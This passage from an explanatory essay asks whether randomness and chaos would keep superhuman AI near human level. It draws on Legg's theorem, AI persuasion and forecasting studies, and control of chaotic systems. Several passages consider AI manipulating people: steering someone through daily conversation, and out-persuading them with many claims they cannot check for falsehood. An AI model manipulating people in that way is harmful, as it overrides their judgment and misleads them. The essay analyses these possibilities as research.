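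Language models have made a new kind of information usable. *Large language models predict cognition and education* applied them to essays that people born in Britain in 1958 had written as children. The models predicted mental ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. This was probably easier than predicting an eviction six years ahead, because writing an essay requires some of the abilities being predicted. It still shows how the lowest achievable prediction error can fall. The essays had existed for decades, but using them for prediction on this scale would have been impractical without a machine that could read them.

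Neither study shows that a cleverer algorithm would do much better with the Fragile Families data. Cantrell's team used standard methods and leaves open how well newer ones, such as neural networks already trained on many other tables of data, would perform.

### Legg's theorem

Some limits on prediction would remain even without chance or missing data. The 2006 paper *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* by Shane Legg, who also worked on the goal-based definition of intelligence, proves one of them. It considers endless sequences of 0s and 1s that a computer program generates. A predictor is another program that takes the sequence so far and predicts the next symbol. It has unlimited time and memory, and it succeeds if it eventually stops making mistakes. Complexity is again the length in bits of the shortest program.

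Success on any single sequence is easy, because a predictor can contain the program that generates the sequence and run it. Some very simple predictors also succeed on very complex sequences. For example, if a sequence begins with a billion random symbols and then continues with 0s forever, a predictor that always predicts 0 will eventually be right every time.

But no program can learn to predict every sequence. Given any predictor, we can write a program that runs it and produces the opposite of each guess. For example, a predictor that guesses 0 first and then always repeats the last symbol it saw will be wrong every time on the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … A predictor that guesses at random will still do no better than a coin toss, because the program can produce whichever symbol the predictor is less likely to guess.

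Legg used this to show that a powerful predictor can't be simple. Suppose a predictor can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to *n* bits. It can't learn the sequence that makes every one of its guesses wrong, so that sequence must have a complexity of more than *n* bits. But a program can generate the sequence by running the predictor and reversing each guess, which takes only a short extra instruction. The predictor must therefore be at least about *n* bits long. Legg also proved that a predictor only slightly longer than *n* bits is enough, though it might take an astronomical time to make each guess.

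GraphCast has 36.7 million parameters, which take up about 1.2 billion bits at 32 bits each. The theorem implies that no program of that size could learn to predict all sequences whose complexity is much greater than 1.2 billion bits. Such a program might still predict many of them, including the ones that matter to its users.

This limit differs from irreducible error because every symbol in the sequence follows from a definite rule. A second predictor, only slightly more complex than the first, could predict the whole sequence correctly. The extra complexity can't come from the sequence itself, but a real system can get it from the rest of the world. For example, a short learning program can produce a predictor far more complex than itself by training on a huge amount of data.

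Unlike the weather, an opponent might change its behavior to contradict a forecast. If a rival army had an exact copy of the program an agency used to predict its moves, and all the reports that went into it, the army could run the program every morning and do the opposite of the prediction. The agency would have to keep its program secret or change it faster than the rival could copy it.

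## Would noise and error keep a superhuman system close to human level?

Randomness limits machines as well as people, but it keeps machines close to human level only if people are already near the limit. Some sceptics about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) think this is true of several important tasks.

### The case for a low ceiling

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes two kinds of task that leave little room to outperform humans. Some, such as noughts and crosses, are so easy that people do them almost perfectly. Others are so hard that no amount of intelligence would be enough to do them well, and chaos creates tasks of this kind. Even a system with unlimited computing power and the best possible instruments would face quantum uncertainty about every atom, which chaos can magnify until it affects things we can see.

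Heninger and Johnson suspect that this applies to brains too, because single nerve cells and small networks of them sometimes behave chaotically. If so, a machine couldn't always predict how someone would respond to what it told them, which would make precise, long-term manipulation harder. But they leave open whether chaos in cells affects behaviour as a whole. A manipulator also may not need such precise predictions, since a confidence trickster can succeed without knowing what his victim will say next.

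In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that machines are far better than people at chess, but they attribute this to speed, which they think is irrelevant in most areas. They believe that in many other tasks the irreducible error is high and human performance is "essentially near that limit". For example, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

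Experiments could show these predictions to be wrong, which makes them more useful than a general argument about limits. But they are not completely precise, because Narayanan and Kapoor are unsure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience. If an AI won an argument only because it never got tired, it would be unclear whether their prediction had failed.

### The case for a high ceiling

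In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, on the site Read the Sequences, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people are nowhere near the limit.

In the story, the average person has an IQ of 140 by our standards, and scientists as able as Einstein are common. One night the stars begin to flicker. Every second, one star brightens or dims, which gives the Earth at most one bit. After about a month and a half, people have received 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte. They work out that the message is a grid of 256 rows, and some suspect it shows objects in five-dimensional space. To avoid theories that merely fit the data, they show the first 32 rows to bright students and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224. Another grid arrives every ten years. By the fifth, they know enough about the aliens' physics to predict the grid almost exactly.

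Yudkowsky argues that people extract very little of the information in their data. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that there is a limit, because each additional bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But that limit can be far above what we are used to. A hundred bits, if none is redundant, are enough to pick out one theory from about 10³⁰.

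This only works if the bits are relevant to the question. For an apple falling near the ground, the predictions of Einstein and Newton differ by roughly a billionth at most, which no webcam could detect. A superintelligence might think of Einstein's theory, which is all Yudkowsky claims, but it could not learn from the three frames that the theory was true. A commenter on Overcoming Bias similarly objected that so little data would fit many different alien psychologies, so no one could learn from it how to manipulate the aliens. In the story, people manipulate the aliens only after the aliens have started talking to them.

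The people also have plenty of time, because three days for the aliens are half a billion years for them. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom writes that a mind running 10,000 times faster than ours could read a book in a few seconds, and one running a million times faster could do a thousand years of thinking in a working day. He adds that a large enough group of well-organised minds might far outperform any existing organisation, even if none of its members was exceptional.

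Physics allows far more computation than brains perform. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit takes a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain uses about 20 watts, enough to erase nearly 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ operations per second would probably be enough to match the brain, though he gave a wide range. If each operation erased 100 bits, an ideal computer using 20 watts could perform nearly 70,000 times that many operations per second. Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter could in principle perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, though nobody knows how to build anything close to that.

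More computation doesn't necessarily improve predictions. A weather forecaster whose computer became a million times faster would still have the same thermometer readings. To find out whether people are close to the limit in a particular task, we have to test it.

### Has AI passed the best human persuaders?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with several groups of people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them. Nobody told them which it was. Afterwards they rated the proposal again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among participants who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

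The human experts were skilled and had good reason to try hard. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them |
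|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row comes from a slightly different analysis, so its figures add up to a little more than the others.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the AI's factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims a group made closely predicted how persuasive it was. The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor, and participants mostly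 couldn't tell when claims were false.

The debaters improved by only about a point after coaching, which may have been chance, even though they had practiced against the AI and used a tool that showed what it would have written in their place. The AI was still four points ahead, so they had reached the limit of what people can do at a keyboard. Without the AI results, they would have seemed close to the limit of persuasion itself. Performance can therefore level off among the best people for reasons other than irreducible error. The result also counts against the view that speed hardly matters outside games.

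It doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion against self-interest, because participants gave up nothing by agreeing with a policy. In a further experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by an average of 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test with a £20 bonus, because people often give to charity willingly. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as falsified or soon to be. A £1 donation is not enough to show that for persuasion against self-interest.

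The audience may also limit the effect, because people can't read much faster even though an AI can write faster. Roughly tripling the number of claims added about four points. If the pattern continued, another four points would take about 110 claims and 5,700 words. At 240 words a minute, people would need about 24 minutes to read them, compared with 8 for the AI's messages in the experiment.

People also forget. When the researchers asked them again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Nobody in these experiments spoke face to face or knew the person they were trying to persuade, so people such as friends and doctors may still have an advantage over AI.

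### Has AI passed the best human forecasters?

AI has also been catching up quickly in forecasting, though it is less clear that it has overtaken the best people. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, professional forecasters on Metaculus scored higher than AI systems in each of four quarterly comparisons up to mid-2025, though one of the gaps could have been due to chance. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) still put its professionals ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

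In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions covered about four months and included the price of oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict building data centres. Entrants earned the most points by being closest to the truth for longest. One man in Texas built the winning system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

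Cup entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and luck can affect the result of a single contest. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such successes to "exhibition results".

The most direct comparison of AI with superforecasters comes from ForecastBench, a continuing test with hundreds of questions in each round. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The institute considers the evidence stronger that AI has matched superforecasters than that it has surpassed them. It also warns that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions from those the newest systems answer, so the comparison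 relies on a statistical adjustment.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their predictions, although people forecast better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer. The objection still matters here because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was particularly about teams. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

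Half of the questions on ForecastBench come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and entrants can see the current market price, which is itself a forecast. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared the accuracy of 527 entries with that of the market. Of these, 442 were reliably less accurate, and none was reliably more accurate after allowing for the number of entries tested. The superforecasters and the leading AI system, from Cassi AI, came closest to being reliably more accurate. On the 57 market questions with known outcomes, the superforecasters had a better Brier score than the market, 0.083 compared with 0.100.

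These similar scores could mean that people, machines and markets have all nearly reached a low ceiling, or that AI happens to be passing the human level as it improves. The superforecasters' score of 0.083 could in principle fall to zero, but nobody knows how much of it is irreducible. The best way to find out is to see whether AI systems keep improving.

There are some signs that AI forecasters will surpass good human ones. Telling the Future describes AI forecasters that can't open some web pages people can read and that sometimes misapply the rules of probability. If systems with such repairable faults already match good human forecasters, those people are probably not at the limit of forecasting accuracy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress year after year. Repeated errors in the same direction look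 like bias, which better forecasters could remove. But the forecasts are all related, so the repeated errors may also be due to bad luck.

So far, the tests have mostly covered short-term questions about whether something will happen. A government deciding on a policy needs to know what would happen if it adopted the policy, perhaps years later. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at such "if" questions. Good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check forecasts they made many years ahead.

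### Small advantages used many times

Even if randomness leaves room for only a small advantage, someone who can use that advantage repeatedly may gain a great deal, as Kelly's bettor does. One of the developers behind Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, according to Hindustan Times. If a bettor's tips on even-odds bets were right 55% of the time, each tip would contain only about 0.007 bits of information. By staking the share of her money that maximizes long-run growth, she could typically match those gains, nearly 16 doublings, with about 2,200 bets, or ten a day.

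This was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so luck may have contributed. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives a similar warning about a company that claims to be beating the stock market by 25%.

The advantage also shrinks when rivals get the same tools. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* quotes Preseen's other founder, who expects AI systems to dominate prediction markets soon. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening and the market price implies 50%. A bettor who knows the true chance can grow her money at a rate of 0.029 doublings per bet. If rivals push the price to 58%, her advantage falls from 10 percentage points to 2, and her growth rate falls to 0.0012 doublings per bet, about a twenty-fourth of what it was. For small advantages, the growth rate is roughly proportional to the square of the advantage, so rivals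 who forecast slightly less accurately than she does can still remove most of her profit.

A system far ahead of everyone else would keep its advantage for longer, although its own large bets would also move the price. Some small advantages don't depend on beating anyone. For example, an engineer who makes batteries 2% better every year keeps the gain even when other engineers do the same.

### Steering what cannot be predicted

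A system may be able to control something even if it can't predict what that thing would do by itself. In 1990, Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke at the University of Maryland showed how to control a chaotic system with very small nudges. Their method waits until the chaotic system comes close to a state it could stay in, such as a pencil balanced on its point, and then nudges it back each time it starts to drift away.

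Imagine a ball on a circular track 1,000 metres long. At each step, its distance past the starting line doubles, so a ball at 3 metres moves to 6, and one at 700 metres goes round to 400. An observer can measure the ball's position to within a centimetre. The error in her prediction doubles with each step, so after 17 steps it is longer than the track and she cannot predict where the ball will be.

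Now suppose she can also push the ball by up to a metre at each step. She waits until it comes within about half a metre of the line, which takes about 2,000 steps on average. From then on, she measures its distance from the line and pushes it back by twice that amount, to cancel the doubling. Her measurement may be a centimetre out, which can leave the ball 2 centimetres from the line. But the error no longer builds up, so she can now predict where the ball will be in a million steps.

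She can also shorten the wait, because a push of one metre grows to more than a kilometre after ten doublings. With well-chosen pushes, she can bring the ball to the line from anywhere on the track in about ten steps. The sensitivity that ruins her forecasts also amplifies her pushes. NASA exploited similar sensitivity in the 1980s to send an old satellite to a comet with very little fuel.

This kind of control needs a continuous supply of information, at least 1 bit per step for the ball. If the observer's instruments failed for 17 steps, she would lose track of the ball completely. She also has to be able to reach the ball and know what her push will do. The atmosphere is much harder to steer. A small disturbance today could change where it rains in three weeks, but nobody can work out which disturbance would bring rain to a particular farm. To correct the weather as it developed, a system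 would need both instruments and a way to push the air across a huge area.

People may be easier to steer than the weather, because a system that talked to someone every day could watch how they reacted and adjust what it told them. Heninger and Johnson's argument about manipulation, by contrast, assumes that the manipulator has to predict its victim. Hackenburg and colleagues mention repeated conversations as a topic for future research, so we don't know whether the effects of these conversations would add up. The system would also need access to the person, which it could lose if they stopped replying or a platform blocked its account.

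Some plans don't require predicting the unpredictable, and a comment on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* suggests that a capable system would make plans of this kind. For example, a city can build a flood barrier without knowing which year the flood will come.

### Gathering new information

A system can also lower the irreducible error by making new observations. Yudkowsky's scientists had to wait ten years for each grid, but a system that could run experiments would choose its own data. It could find the right explanation among a million with twenty well-chosen experiments, just as a person could find the prize among a million boxes with twenty questions.

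Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the outside world limits how fast anyone can learn. The program AlphaZero took only a few hours to teach itself to play chess better than any person, because it could play millions of games against itself. Developing self-driving cars has taken more than two decades, partly because mistakes on real roads can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same difficulty with drug trials and economic policy, since societies probably won't, and shouldn't, allow a rapid increase in experiments on people.

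Faster thinking doesn't shorten the wait for experimental results. Suppose a research project takes ten years, seven spent thinking and three spent waiting for results. A system that thought a million times faster would still need about three years, so it would finish only about three times sooner. It might save more time by designing better experiments or running several at once. Twenty experiments that each took a month could be finished in one month if none depended on the others' results, but would take twenty months if each depended on the one before.

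Waiting for experiments therefore limits how quickly a system could pull ahead of people, but it doesn't set a level the system can never pass. The delay matters less in mathematics, where researchers rarely have to wait for an experiment, than in medicine, where finding out whether a drug prevents dementia may take years.
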